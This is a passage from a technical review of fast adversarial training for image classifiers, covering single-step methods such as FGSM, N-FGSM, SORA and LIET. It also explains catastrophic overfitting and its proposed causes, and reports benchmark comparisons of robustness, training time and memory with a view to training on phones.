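| Standard | 95.2% | 9.2% | 0.0% |
| FGSM | 91.4% | 51.0% | 0.0% |
| PGD-7 | 87.3% | 86.1% | 45.8% |
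| Universal, alternating updates | 93.5% | 91.8% | 17.2% |

Universal training gave the best protection against universal perturbations and lowered clean accuracy by less than two points. The low-cost version still reached 86.1% accuracy against them. The loss of accuracy was larger on ImageNet, where the perturbation budget was 10/255. With AlexNet, an early image classifier, accuracy under a universal perturbation was 42.0% with alternating updates, 28.3% with the low-cost version and 3.9% after standard training.

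Such a model is protected against a single pattern prepared in advance and applied to any image, but it has little protection against perturbations computed for each image. Anyone whose phone takes part in federated learning can compute these, so 17.2% is the more relevant figure.

### A shared start for an individual attack

A universal perturbation is more useful as the starting point for FGSM. Pan, Li and Yao (2024), in *Adversarial Initialization with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, got this idea from a flaw they saw in FGSM-PGI. Data augmentation changes each image slightly from epoch to epoch, and a shift of a single pixel is enough to change the gradient's signs. They argued that over many epochs, the stored perturbation becomes universal for all the versions of one image.

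In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, FGSM and PGD perturbations computed for the original images lost much of their effect on augmented copies. The stored perturbations from FGSM-PGI worked about equally well on the originals and the copies, and they worked better on the copies than the FGSM and PGD perturbations did.

If one perturbation can work for every version of an image, it might also work for different images. Pan and colleagues built FGSM-UAP on this idea. It adds a shared perturbation to each image, takes one FGSM step from there along the image's own gradient, and trains on the result with the regulariser from FGSM-PGI. It also updates the shared perturbation using the signs of the new gradients. The simplest of its three versions uses one perturbation for all images. Another uses one per class, which would remove the conflict between the two classes in the linear example. In the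 third, a small extra network picks one of 50 perturbations based on the features that the model has extracted from an image.

These are their results on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack:

| Start | Perturbations stored | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per image (FGSM-PGI) | 50,000 | 79.30% | 48.97% |
| One for all images | 1 | 79.28% | 48.67% |
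| One per class | 10 | 79.76% | 48.77% |
| Chosen by features | 50 | 79.50% | 49.18% |

Replacing 50,000 perturbations with one lowered robust accuracy by only 0.3 points and cut storage from 614 MB to 12 kB. Even for images of 224 by 224 pixels, a single perturbation takes 0.6 MB.

Choosing by features gained half a point over the single perturbation, but it requires an extra forward pass. Pan and colleagues call the added computation negligible, but by the count used above, the pass adds 1 to a total of 7 or 8, or about an eighth. Using 30 or 100 perturbations instead of 50 made hardly any difference.

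On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, FGSM-PGI came out slightly ahead when Pan and Yao ran all the methods under equal conditions. Pan and colleagues had earlier reported higher robust accuracy for all three shared versions, at 18.1% to 18.6% against 17.6% for FGSM-PGI. That comparison was unfair because their own runs used weight averaging, while the FGSM-PGI figures are identical to those Jia and colleagues published in 2022, before adding it to their method.

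A shared perturbation works better as a starting point than as the whole attack because the FGSM step corrects it for each image. If the step is as large as the budget, a pixel that the shared perturbation has moved the wrong way returns to its original value, as in Free-m. Starting from a shared perturbation can improve on FGSM from the original image only because neural networks are not linear. In a linear model, FGSM from the original image is the best possible attack. In a neural network, the gradient at a point where the loss is already higher can differ from the gradient at the original image, and may be a better guide to the worst perturbation.

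The choice of starting perturbation seems to matter little, as long as it is adversarial. In these experiments, perturbations from the same image, an unrelated image or the whole dataset gave nearly the same robustness. The shared start and FGSM-BP are therefore more practical on a phone than storing a perturbation for each image. Both update the perturbation with every minibatch, so a client can benefit within its first pass over the data.

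## Single-step training and catastrophic overfitting

A single attack step can also start from random noise, which needs no storage and works from a client's first image. Training this way takes about 1.7 times as much computation as standard training, compared with 7.7 times for PGD-10. But it sometimes leads to catastrophic overfitting, in which the model suddenly loses nearly all its robustness to multi-step attacks. Several remedies add almost no computation, though most have failed on at least one dataset. The collapse is also hard to detect without running a multi-step attack, which requires the extra computation that single-step training is meant to avoid.

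### FGSM from a random start

Before 2020, most researchers believed that FGSM training gave no protection against PGD. Free-m did give protection, although it also takes full-sized FGSM steps. Wong and colleagues put this down to where the steps start: FGSM starts from the unaltered image, and Free-m from an earlier perturbation. As they doubted that this perturbation suited the new images, they guessed that any start other than zero would do. Their version of FGSM training draws a random perturbation and takes one step from there:

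δ₀ = a random value between −ε and +ε for each pixel

δ = Π( δ₀ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, x + δ₀, y)) )

They tested it on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, using a PGD attack with 50 steps and ten random starts:

| Start | Step size α | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered image | 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Previous minibatch | 8/255 | 86.02% | 42.37% |
| Random | 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
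| Random | 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

Each run took about 12 minutes. The best one was as robust as Free-8, which took 21 minutes on a similar schedule, so replaying minibatches seemed unnecessary. Wong and colleagues also called the method as effective as PGD training. This is true compared with older published results, but PGD-7 reached 50.69% robust accuracy when trained with their faster schedule.

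FGSM with a random start reached 45% robust accuracy in 6.3 minutes (15 epochs of 25 seconds each), while PGD-7 and Free-8 each took about 17.5 minutes. The paper's headline comparison is 6 minutes against 10 hours for the original Free-8, but most of that gap comes from the shorter schedule and lower-precision arithmetic.

On ImageNet with ε = 2/255, FGSM training took 12 hours and reached 43.4% robust accuracy, while Free-4 took 52 hours and reached 43.3%. Part of this speed-up came from training on smaller images at first. Clean accuracy was lower with FGSM, at 60.9% compared with 64.4% for Free-4.

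Since FGSM is a weak attack, Wong and colleagues also checked small MNIST networks with a method that determines exactly whether any allowed perturbation changes the prediction. With a perturbation budget of 0.1, 96.8% of test images were provably safe after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

Thirty VGG16 training steps on a phone's A12 chip would take at least 6 seconds with FGSM, compared with 28 seconds for PGD-10 and 3.6 for standard training. With only 60 MB of memory free, swapping would take about 19 seconds for FGSM and 106 for PGD-10.

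### How a model loses its robustness

The two rows with 0.00% show catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues named. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, followed one such run on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 and plain FGSM. Within a single epoch, around the 23rd, these figures for the test images changed:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
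| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the input gradient at an image and the input gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A cosine of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles. FGSM computes one gradient and follows it to the edge of the budget, so it finds the worst perturbation only if the gradient changes little along the way.

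For example, suppose that the loss on an image is 0.5, and that moving every pixel by t/255 along the gradient's sign changes it to

0.5 + 0.6t − 0.075t²

The loss rises to 1.7 at t = 4 and falls back to 0.5 at t = 8. FGSM steps directly to t = 8, so it doesn't increase the loss. PGD with steps of 2 reaches a loss of 1.4 at t = 2 and then 1.7 at t = 4, where the gradient is zero.

Real models show the same pattern. Teymourian and colleagues, who developed the SORA method, tested a model that had collapsed during FGSM training. It classified 91.3% of images correctly under FGSM with a budget of 5/255, but only 38.2% with the smaller budget of 3/255. Its accuracy was 0.2% under PGD with a budget of 3/255.

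Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, saved the model every 25 minibatches and found that the steep fall in accuracy under attack took only 75 minibatches. Between two checkpoints 100 minibatches apart, accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11% while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, so someone watching only clean accuracy would have thought training was going well.

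### What the random start does

Wong and colleagues suggested that a random start helps because the model trains on perturbations throughout the budget, whereas plain FGSM moves every pixel by exactly ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD-10 and setting each pixel's final perturbation to −ε or +ε. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10, so perturbations smaller than ε weren't necessary.

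They argued that the random start mainly makes the perturbation smaller. With a budget of 8, a step of 10 and a positive gradient, a pixel that starts at +3 ends at the limit of +8, but one that starts at −6 reaches only +4. Over all starts, the root-mean-square change is about 7.1. FGSM works better with smaller perturbations because the gradient can change less over a shorter distance. With a step of 16, every pixel reaches the limit wherever it starts, which explains why that run collapsed like plain FGSM.

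If the size of the perturbation is what matters, a shorter step without a random start should work as well. It did with early stopping, when FGSM with a step of 7/255 reached 45.4% robust accuracy, compared with 45.6% for the random start and 36.4% for plain FGSM.

A random start lets FGSM training work at larger perturbation budgets, but it doesn't eliminate catastrophic overfitting. In these experiments, plain FGSM worked up to a budget of 6/255 and FGSM with a random start worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy with the random start was 0%. Free-8 and PGD-2 also collapsed, although at larger budgets. Even at 8/255, the outcome depends on the network. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues on CIFAR-10, random-start training averaged 47% accuracy under PGD-10 with one variant of ResNet-18, 16% with another, and 0.1% with a wide residual network.

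Catastrophic overfitting can also occur in small networks. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single layer of four filters. One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified noise, and setting it to zero raised gradient alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

### Remedies and what they cost

**GradAlign**, Andriushchenko and Flammarion's own remedy, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss:

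L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ · [ 1 − cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Here η is random noise within the budget, and λ was 0.2 in Teymourian and colleagues' tests. The penalty prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even with a budget of 32/255, and in runs of 200 epochs. But the penalty contains gradients, so updating the weights requires differentiating a gradient. Training took three times as long as with FGSM, which is about five times as long as standard training and, by the (3 + 2K)/3 rule, as long as PGD-6.

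GradAlign has had mixed results in later tests. On PathMNIST, a dataset of small colon tissue images in nine classes, Teymourian and colleagues tried five values of λ and never got more than 8.7% accuracy under PGD-10. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that GradAlign collapsed in all three CIFAR-10 runs with a budget of 16/255.

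Using **larger noise** takes much less computation. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried to simplify GradAlign by comparing the model's outputs instead of its gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then found that they could drop the comparison and keep only the noise.

*Make Some Noise* (2022) presents a similar method, N-FGSM, which treats the noise as data augmentation rather than part of the attack. It usually draws noise of up to 2ε, takes an FGSM step of size ε from there, and doesn't clip the result to the budget. With ε = 8/255, a pixel of brightness 120 might get noise of +14 and a step of +8, ending at 142. An attacker within the budget could raise it to at most 128. The method takes no more computation than FGSM from a random start.

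The right settings depend on the data, however. In tests by Teymourian and colleagues, N-FGSM reached 18.8% accuracy under PGD-10 on PathMNIST. Halving the step size raised this to 37.1% but lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 48.7% to 39.8%.

**Adaptive step sizes** are meant to end each step before the loss starts to fall. ATAS sets the step for each image to γ / (c + √v), where v is a running average of the squared length of that image's gradient. With the usual settings for a budget of 8/255, the step is close to 16/255 for a very small gradient, 8/255 for a gradient of length 0.01, and 1.5/255 for one of length 0.1. ATAS stores data for every training image, and Teymourian and colleagues couldn't fit it on their graphics card for Tiny ImageNet. FGSM-CKPT, another method they describe, tries several fractions of the full step, which takes a forward pass for each, and trains on the one with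 the lowest accuracy.

| Method | Computation, relative to standard training | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM with random start | 1.7 | Almost none |
| N-FGSM | 1.7 | Almost none |
| ATAS | 1.7 | Data for every training image |
| SORA | 1.7 | Almost none |
| GradAlign | About 5 | Roughly that of tripling the minibatch |
| PGD-10 | 7.7 | Almost none |

### PertAlign: a warning from a gradient already at hand

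SORA gets its information about the loss from the weight update. Single-step training computes an input gradient g at the random start to choose the attack direction. As in Free-m, the backward pass for the weight update also yields an input gradient g′ at the perturbed image, with almost no extra computation. Free-m has to replay the minibatch because it uses g′ for its next attack step, whereas SORA only derives a few numbers from g′ and needs no replay.

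PertAlign is the cosine between the two gradients:

PertAlign = cos( ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η, y), ∇ₓ L(θ, x + η + δ, y) )

It is close to 1 if the gradient has kept its direction during the attack step. For a small step of size α, Teymourian and colleagues showed that

1 − PertAlign ≈ (α²/2) · ‖h⊥‖²

where h is the rate at which the gradient changes along the step, divided by the gradient's length, and h⊥ is the part of h at right angles to the gradient. GradAlign's measure compares gradients in a similar way but looks in a random direction. PertAlign looks in the direction of the attack, where the loss usually curves more.

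In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10, PertAlign began to fall at minibatch 3,775, but accuracy under FGSM and PGD did not visibly diverge until around minibatch 3,825. GradAlign's measure also signaled the divergence about 50 minibatches early, but computing it requires extra passes through the network.

### How SORA sets the step size

SORA (short for second-order adaptive) treats the loss along the attack direction as a parabola. If p contains the signs of g, the slope of the loss at the start of the step is p · g, which equals ‖g‖₁, the sum of the absolute values in g. After a step of size α, the slope is p · g′. The slope of a parabola changes at a constant rate, so the ratio of the two slopes shows where the top is:

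r = (p · g′) / ‖g‖₁

α* = α / (1 − r)

In the earlier example, the slope is 0.6 at t = 0 and −0.6 at t = 8, so the ratio r is −1. The formula gives 8 / 2 = 4, the top of the curve. If the slope had only halved, r would be 0.5 and the top would be at 16. If r is 1 or more, the loss is still climbing at least as fast as at t = 0, so SORA uses the largest step it allows.

In practice, Teymourian and colleagues replace α in the numerator with a constant, α₀ = 0.02 (about 5/255), and cap the step at 2ε:

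α* = min( 2ε, α₀ / (1 − v) )

Here v is a running average of r that starts at 0.99. For each minibatch, the program

1. adds random noise η between −ε and +ε to each image
2. computes g and its signs p
3. draws a step size between 0 and α* for every value in the image, moves the value that far in the direction of p, and clips the result only to valid brightness levels
4. updates the weights on these images and keeps g′ from the same backward pass
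5. updates v to 0.95v + 0.05r and sets α* for later minibatches.

The step size therefore comes from other images and slightly older weights. Teymourian and colleagues justify this by arguing that weights change little in one update and that a collapse affects the whole dataset. The step size also takes time to respond to a change in r. With ε = 8/255, the step stays at the cap until v falls below 0.68. If r dropped suddenly from 0.95 to 0, v would take seven minibatches to fall that far, well within the 50 minibatches of warning in the CIFAR-10 run.

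### What SORA achieves

Teymourian and colleagues tested SORA with the same settings on six datasets. Some of their results follow, alongside those for N-FGSM, with robust accuracy measured under AutoAttack. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data and network | SORA, clean | SORA, robust | N-FGSM, clean | N-FGSM, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 variant | 79.90% | 43.83% | 79.05% | 43.95% |
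| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 variant | 57.26% | 18.56% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| PathMNIST, ResNet-18 variant | 84.88% | 35.54% | 74.86% | 1.90% |
| Tiny ImageNet, wide residual network | 54.59% | 14.31% | 48.47% | 16.58% |

On CIFAR-10, SORA's step size stayed at its cap after the first few minibatches. SORA then amounts to adding noise and taking a step of random size, without clipping, which helps explain why it does about as well as N-FGSM. With a larger budget of 16/255, also on CIFAR-10, SORA was less robust than N-FGSM, with 27.1% accuracy under PGD-10 compared with 29.2%.

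On PathMNIST, where α* kept changing, removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 17.2%. But Teymourian and colleagues had used PathMNIST to choose α₀ and the averaging rate, because CIFAR-10 never triggered the mechanism. The large lead over N-FGSM on PathMNIST therefore partly reflects tuning, and N-FGSM did much better there with a shorter step. The 3-point lead on ImageNet-100 is better evidence, since they did no tuning there.

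SORA is also sensitive to its settings. Raising α₀ from 0.02 to 0.05 reduced its PathMNIST accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.6% to 19.9%. With the larger value, the step stays at its cap until v falls to about 0.2, which is probably too late.

### Three explanations from 2026

Researchers agree that the loss around each image becomes strongly curved during a collapse. Three papers from 2026 offer different accounts of how this comes about:

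| Explanation | Proposed by | Main tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model overfits to a fixed step size | Teymourian and colleagues | Six image datasets and several types of network, mostly with ε = 8/255 |
| The weights drift in a direction that barely affects the training loss | Pan | Plain FGSM training of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
| The model learns a backdoor-like shortcut | Zhao and colleagues | Two variants of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, mostly with ε = 16/255 |

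#### A fixed step size

Teymourian and colleagues call their explanation epsilon overfitting. If every training perturbation has the same large size, the model can lower its loss at that distance from each image while remaining vulnerable to smaller perturbations. This fits their collapsed models, whose accuracy under FGSM varied sharply with the perturbation budget.

They object that the size of perturbations, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion understood it, can't explain why N-FGSM works. Extending the calculation for the random start to the other methods supports them. The figures below are root-mean-square changes per pixel value, on the assumption that the noise and the gradient's signs are unrelated:

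| Training on CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Typical change, in 255ths | Usual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 8.0 | Collapses |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 7.1 | Often stays robust |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 8.0 | Collapses |
| SORA at its largest step | 10.3 | Stays robust |
| N-FGSM | 12.2 | Stays robust |

The methods with the largest perturbations stayed robust. But varied perturbations aren't always essential, because PGD-10 worked just as well when every pixel moved by exactly ε. Perhaps only single-step attacks need variety, to make up for being weak. The SORA experiments give only limited evidence that variety helps. On PathMNIST, removing the random step sizes lowered accuracy under PGD-10 by 0.2 points, although the noise and the changing α* still provided some variety.

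#### Drifting weights

Pan compared the current weights with their running average, which many training programs already keep. When the current weights collapsed, the average kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD-10. Pan then tested models along a straight line between the average and the collapsed weights. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, but accuracy under PGD-10 fell by a relative 69% to 77%. Since the loss is nearly flat in that direction, its gradient does little to move the weights back toward the average.

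The loss may understate how much the model improves. Pan's training uses label smoothing, which trains the model to spread part of its confidence over the wrong classes. With a setting of 0.4 and ten classes, even a perfect model has a loss of about 1.44, while guessing gives 2.30, so a large improvement can be a small percentage change in the loss. Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw accuracy under FGSM double during a collapse, which suggests that their model did improve against the attack it was trained on.

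Pan's remedy is to reset the weights to the average when robust accuracy on validation images drops by more than 8 points. When he added the reset to a training method that had collapsed in two of four runs, none of four runs collapsed. Pan notes that four runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate as high as 53%. The reset did not prevent plain FGSM training from collapsing, where the average eventually deteriorates too.

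#### A backdoor-like shortcut

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give a certain answer whenever an input contains a trigger pattern. According to Zhao and colleagues, the perturbations that FGSM computes against a collapsed model contain a weak pattern shared by all images of a class. The model uses this pattern to recognise the class, so the attack helps it answer correctly.

To test this, they added a term to the training loss that pushes each perturbation away from the average for its class. Random-start FGSM training then kept 34% accuracy under PGD-10 instead of falling to 0%. They also found that collapsed models had some weights far from their layer's average, and penalising such weights prevented collapse in all three runs. One epoch of ordinary training on clean images could restore a collapsed model, but the collapse tended to return.

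Their other evidence is harder to reconcile with the theory. In collapsed models, the perturbations for different classes overlapped almost completely, which is odd if perturbations reveal the class. Zhao and colleagues answer that the pattern revealing the class is only a small part of each perturbation. A penalty that prevents collapse doesn't necessarily remove its cause, since noise and quite different penalties also prevent it.

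#### Do they conflict?

The three accounts mostly describe different things: the loss around an image, the path of the weights, and the content of the perturbations. So all three could be true of the same training run. For example, a drift in the weights that training doesn't correct could lead to a network that recognises perturbations of one fixed size.

The two papers disagree more clearly about where the damage is. Zhao and colleagues blame a small number of unusual weights. Pan found that the damage was widespread. Restoring the blocks of weights that had changed most raised accuracy under PGD-10 only from 4% to 13%, compared with 41% before the collapse. These results don't settle the disagreement, because the papers used different budgets and a block can contain both ordinary and unusual weights.

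A smaller disagreement concerns whether the collapse affects all images at once. Teymourian and colleagues treat it as universal. In Pan's run, 16% of the previously robust images became vulnerable at least 100 minibatches before the typical image, starting with those the model had classified least confidently. We would learn more from testing all three explanations on the same runs than from developing further remedies for each.

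### Detecting a collapse without paying for PGD

Wong and colleagues stopped training when accuracy under PGD fell on a small minibatch of training images. Testing a minibatch with PGD-10 takes as much computation as 21 forward passes, or about four FGSM training steps. Testing every 50 steps would add about 8% to the computation, while testing every ten steps would add 42%. Since the steep part of the collapse Pan reported lasted only 75 minibatches, infrequent tests may detect a collapse too late to save the model.

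Resetting too late can ruin the run. In one of Pan's experiments, resetting after a drop of 8 points led to 50.6% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With a threshold of 10 points, the reset came one epoch later, when the average had already deteriorated, and robust accuracy ended at 7.9%.

Shorter attacks can't replace longer ones for detecting catastrophic overfitting. In Pan's tests, accuracy under PGD-3 rose to 86% after the collapse, although PGD-10 defeated the model. A sudden jump in accuracy on the training attack is a sign of trouble that takes no extra computation to detect, but it appears only when the collapse happens.

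PertAlign is the most practical signal so far because it comes from the training step and gives some warning of catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues suggest using it to decide when to switch temporarily from FGSM to PGD training. An earlier method makes that switch when accuracy under PGD drops, but it spends most of its time measuring that accuracy.

Some failures may escape every check of this kind. One of Pan's collapsed runs ended with accuracy under PGD-10 still at 59% on the validation images, and the FGSM and PGD directions still agreed closely. But accuracy under PGD-50 on the test images had fallen to 25.6%.

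## Fast methods compared under equal conditions

The comparisons so far rarely used the same networks, schedules and weight averaging for every method. In April 2026, Pan and Yao published the FastAT Benchmark, which runs more than twenty training methods from one codebase with the same networks, schedule and data. The best single-step methods came within about half a percentage point of PGD training in well under half the time, while Free-m was clearly less robust.

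### One codebase and one schedule

Pan and Yao used each method to train ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a close variant of it on Tiny ImageNet, for 100 epochs with minibatches of 128. The perturbation budget was 8/255. They used no extra images, because leading robust models increasingly train on hundreds of millions of synthetic ones, which makes it hard to tell whether gains come from the method or the added data. They set aside 1,000 CIFAR training images (2,000 for Tiny ImageNet) for validation and kept the saved model that did best on them under PGD-10. They ran each method three times with different random seeds.

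The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, training time, and peak GPU memory. The figure after ± is the standard deviation over the three runs.

| Training | CIFAR-10, robust | Minutes | Memory | Tiny ImageNet, robust | Minutes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-m | 44.34% ± 0.17 | 33 | 1.40 GB | 13.51% ± 0.12 | 138 | 4.57 GB |
| FGSM with random start | 43.09% ± 5.33 | 32 | 1.39 GB | 16.33% ± 0.67 | 135 | 4.56 GB |
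| N-FGSM | 47.77% ± 0.41 | 32 | 1.39 GB | 18.79% ± 0.08 | 136 | 4.56 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% ± 0.08 | 44 | 2.54 GB | 19.55% ± 0.11 | 187 | 18.57 GB |
| FGSM-UAP, one perturbation | 49.44% ± 0.14 | 43 | 1.40 GB | 18.90% ± 0.28 | 183 | 4.58 GB |
| LIET | 49.99% ± 0.15 | 43 | 1.40 GB | 19.88% ± 0.09 | 191 | 4.61 GB |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% ± 0.15 | 117 | 1.39 GB | 19.77% ± 0.16 | 476 | 4.56 GB |

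FGSM-PGI, FGSM-UAP and LIET took 36% to 40% as long to train as PGD. Their output regularisers account for much of the extra time over plain single-step training. N-FGSM, which has no output regulariser, took less than 30% as long as PGD but lost 2.7 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 1.0 on Tiny ImageNet.

The methods' ranking depends on the attack used to test them. On CIFAR-10, LIET had higher accuracy than averaged PGD training under PGD-50 (55.97% vs. 54.17%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack. SSAT, another single-step method, reached 51.46% under PGD-50, compared with 48.83% for Free-m, but fell to 38.33% under AutoAttack, six points below Free-m. PGD tests can therefore overstate the robustness of single-step methods, even when the attack has 50 steps.

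### Why the fair comparison is with averaged PGD

The benchmark lists PGD training twice, with and without weight averaging. Averaging keeps a second copy w̄ of the weights, which moves slightly towards the current weights w after every update:

w̄ ← 0.9995 · w̄ + 0.0005 · w

This averages over roughly the last 2,000 updates, or about five epochs on CIFAR-10.

PGD without averaging reached 44.33% on CIFAR-10, almost exactly the same as Free-m with averaging. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method. Plain PGD must be an exception, but their memory figures support the claim for the rest. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD used 1.30 GB and every other method used at least 1.39 GB, which leaves room for the extra weights that averaging needs. The other two datasets show the same pattern.

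Free-m's robust accuracy is 6.2 points lower than averaged PGD's on CIFAR-10 and 6.3 points lower on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy on unaltered images is also lower, at 75.20% compared with 82.36% on CIFAR-10 and 36.06% compared with 48.07% on Tiny ImageNet.

### How many replays Free-m got

Pan and Yao don't report how many replays or passes over the data Free-m used, but its training time limits the possible combinations. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1,979 seconds with Free-m and 1,996 with plain FGSM. A replay takes as much computation as one standard training step, and an FGSM minibatch takes 1.7 to 2 times as much. The 100 epochs of FGSM therefore took as much computation as about 170 to 200 replays of each image. In about the same time, Free-m could have made 100 passes with two replays, 40 to 50 with four, or 20 to 25 with eight.

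If it made the same 100 passes as the other methods, m was 2. That was by far the least robust setting in Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments. A larger m with fewer passes might have done better in the same time.

Other runs by the same research group suggest that the gap is smaller. In the 2025 experiments that introduced LIET, which used the same types of network and also ran for 100 epochs, Free-m reached 47.43% under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 and 16.34% on Tiny ImageNet. Averaged PGD reached 50.26% and 19.62%, a lead of about three points instead of six. N-FGSM took about as long as Free-m and still beat it, by half a point on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 points on Tiny ImageNet. Free-m's lower rank therefore seems more reliable than the size of the gap.

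### LIET: removing the label from the perturbation

LIET, short for label information elimination training, builds on the idea that a collapsed model classifies an image using label information in the perturbation itself. Pan, Tang and colleagues (2025) found in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* that after a collapse, a perturbation computed for one image and class can make the model assign that class to other images too. To capture this pattern for each class, LIET labels a uniform grey image, which has no content of its own, with that class and computes its FGSM perturbation. During training, it randomly adds or subtracts the pattern for an image's class and computes the FGSM step from the resulting image. This reduces the label information in the new perturbation, which LIET then applies to the original image. A regulariser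 penalises differences between the outputs for the clean and perturbed images, and a form of label smoothing that spreads confidence unevenly over the wrong classes removes further label information.

The ten patterns for CIFAR-10 take up only 123 kB. The program recomputes them once every ten minibatches, which adds about as much computation as one extra image per minibatch.

LIET's advantage is clearer with a larger budget, which the benchmark does not test. In the 2025 experiments with 16/255 on CIFAR-10, LIET reached 25.22% under AutoAttack, compared with 25.09% for averaged PGD and 22.50% for N-FGSM. Free-m, FGSM-PGI and FGSM-UAP all scored below 0.2%. Single-step methods that come close to PGD at 8/255 therefore don't always do so with larger perturbations. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* that robust training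 also lowers clean accuracy more as the budget grows. The benchmark includes neither their method nor SORA.

Pan and Yao helped develop both LIET and FGSM-UAP, and they reimplemented the competing methods themselves. They may know how to tune their own methods better than the competing ones.

### Where the extra memory goes

FGSM-PGI needed 18.57 GB of memory on Tiny ImageNet, about four times as much as most of the other methods, because it stores data for every training image. A 64 by 64 pixel image has 12,288 colour values, so one set of 32-bit perturbations for the 98,000 training images takes 4.8 GB. The running totals of gradient signs take another 4.8 GB. Together, these account for 9.6 of the 14 extra gigabytes, and the rest may be temporary copies.

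FGSM-MEP-CS, a related method that also draws on earlier epochs, needed even more (21.21 GB) and was less robust than FGSM-PGI. FGSM-UAP, which uses a single shared perturbation, needed 4.58 GB and was 0.65 points less robust than FGSM-PGI.

Most of this extra memory would disappear on a phone, since a client with 500 images of this size would need about 70 MB instead of 14 GB. The memory that all the methods need is harder to avoid. Pan and Yao's 4.6 GB is for minibatches of 128, and a phone would have to use much smaller ones.

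### Variation between runs

Some methods gave very different results from one seed to the next. ELLE, a regulariser that encourages the loss to be nearly linear around each image, averaged 32.46% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs at about 47% and one at about 3% would produce these figures. FGSM with a random start varied by 5.33 points, which is too much to say whether it is better or worse than Free-m on CIFAR-10.

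NuAT, which regularises the model's outputs, had the highest robust accuracy of any single-step method on CIFAR-10, at 50.10%. It came last on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and its clean accuracy on CIFAR-100 varied by 14 points between runs. But in the 2025 LIET experiments it reached 19.55% on Tiny ImageNet, nearly twice its benchmark score of 10.20%, so some of the poor results may come from the settings rather than the method.

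The benchmark scores the best saved model rather than the final one, so a small spread doesn't mean that training was stable. Mehouachi and Jabari (2025), in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, ran the benchmark's code to train FGSM with a noisy start and an output regulariser on CIFAR-10. In one of three runs, accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images fell from 47% to 16% at epoch 37. The saved model came from epoch 33 and still scored 39.21% under AutoAttack. The other two runs averaged 49.34%, so someone reading only the final scores would mistake the collapse for a weak run.

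Their own method, lᵖ-FGSM, changes the size of the attack step at each pixel:

δ = ε · sign(g) · ( |g| / ‖g‖_q )^(q−1),  with 1/p + 1/q = 1

Here g is the input gradient and ‖g‖_q is a measure of its length. With q = 1, every pixel moves by ε, as in FGSM. With a larger q, pixels with small gradients move less. At p = 32, a pixel whose gradient is a thousandth of another's moves 80% as far.

The method chooses q for each image based on how concentrated the gradient g is, measured by (‖g‖₁/‖g‖₂)². This is roughly the number of pixel values that matter. It equals 4 for a gradient of (1, 1, 1, 1) and 1.6 for (3, 1, 0, 0). Mehouachi and Jabari saw this number drop sharply when a model collapsed, and they argue that taking full-sized steps on concentrated gradients causes the collapse.

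Replacing the FGSM step with the lᵖ-FGSM step raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 37.28% to 46.77% and increased training time by 2%. Adding a noisy start and an output regulariser raised accuracy to 49.62%, close to LIET's, in 1.42 times the training time of FGSM. On CIFAR-100, lᵖ-FGSM alone collapsed late in training with the setting chosen for CIFAR-10. Its benchmark score of 24.27% does not reflect this because it was measured on a model saved before the collapse.

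### From one graphics card to a phone

Pan and Yao don't name their graphics card, so only the ratios between their times carry over to other hardware. An epoch of FGSM training on CIFAR-10 took 20 seconds in the benchmark and 10 seconds on the NVIDIA A100 that Mehouachi and Jabari used. Even the ratios may change on a phone. Averaged PGD took 3.5 times as long as FGSM in the benchmark, but if it used ten attack steps, as in the LIET experiments, it should have taken 4.6 times as long based on the number of operations. The difference probably comes from work that the attack doesn't repeat, as in the MNIST timings. On a slower processor, passes through the network would take a larger share of the time, so single-step methods could save more than the benchmark suggests. The benchmark doesn't measure energy use or the time spent swapping when memory runs out.

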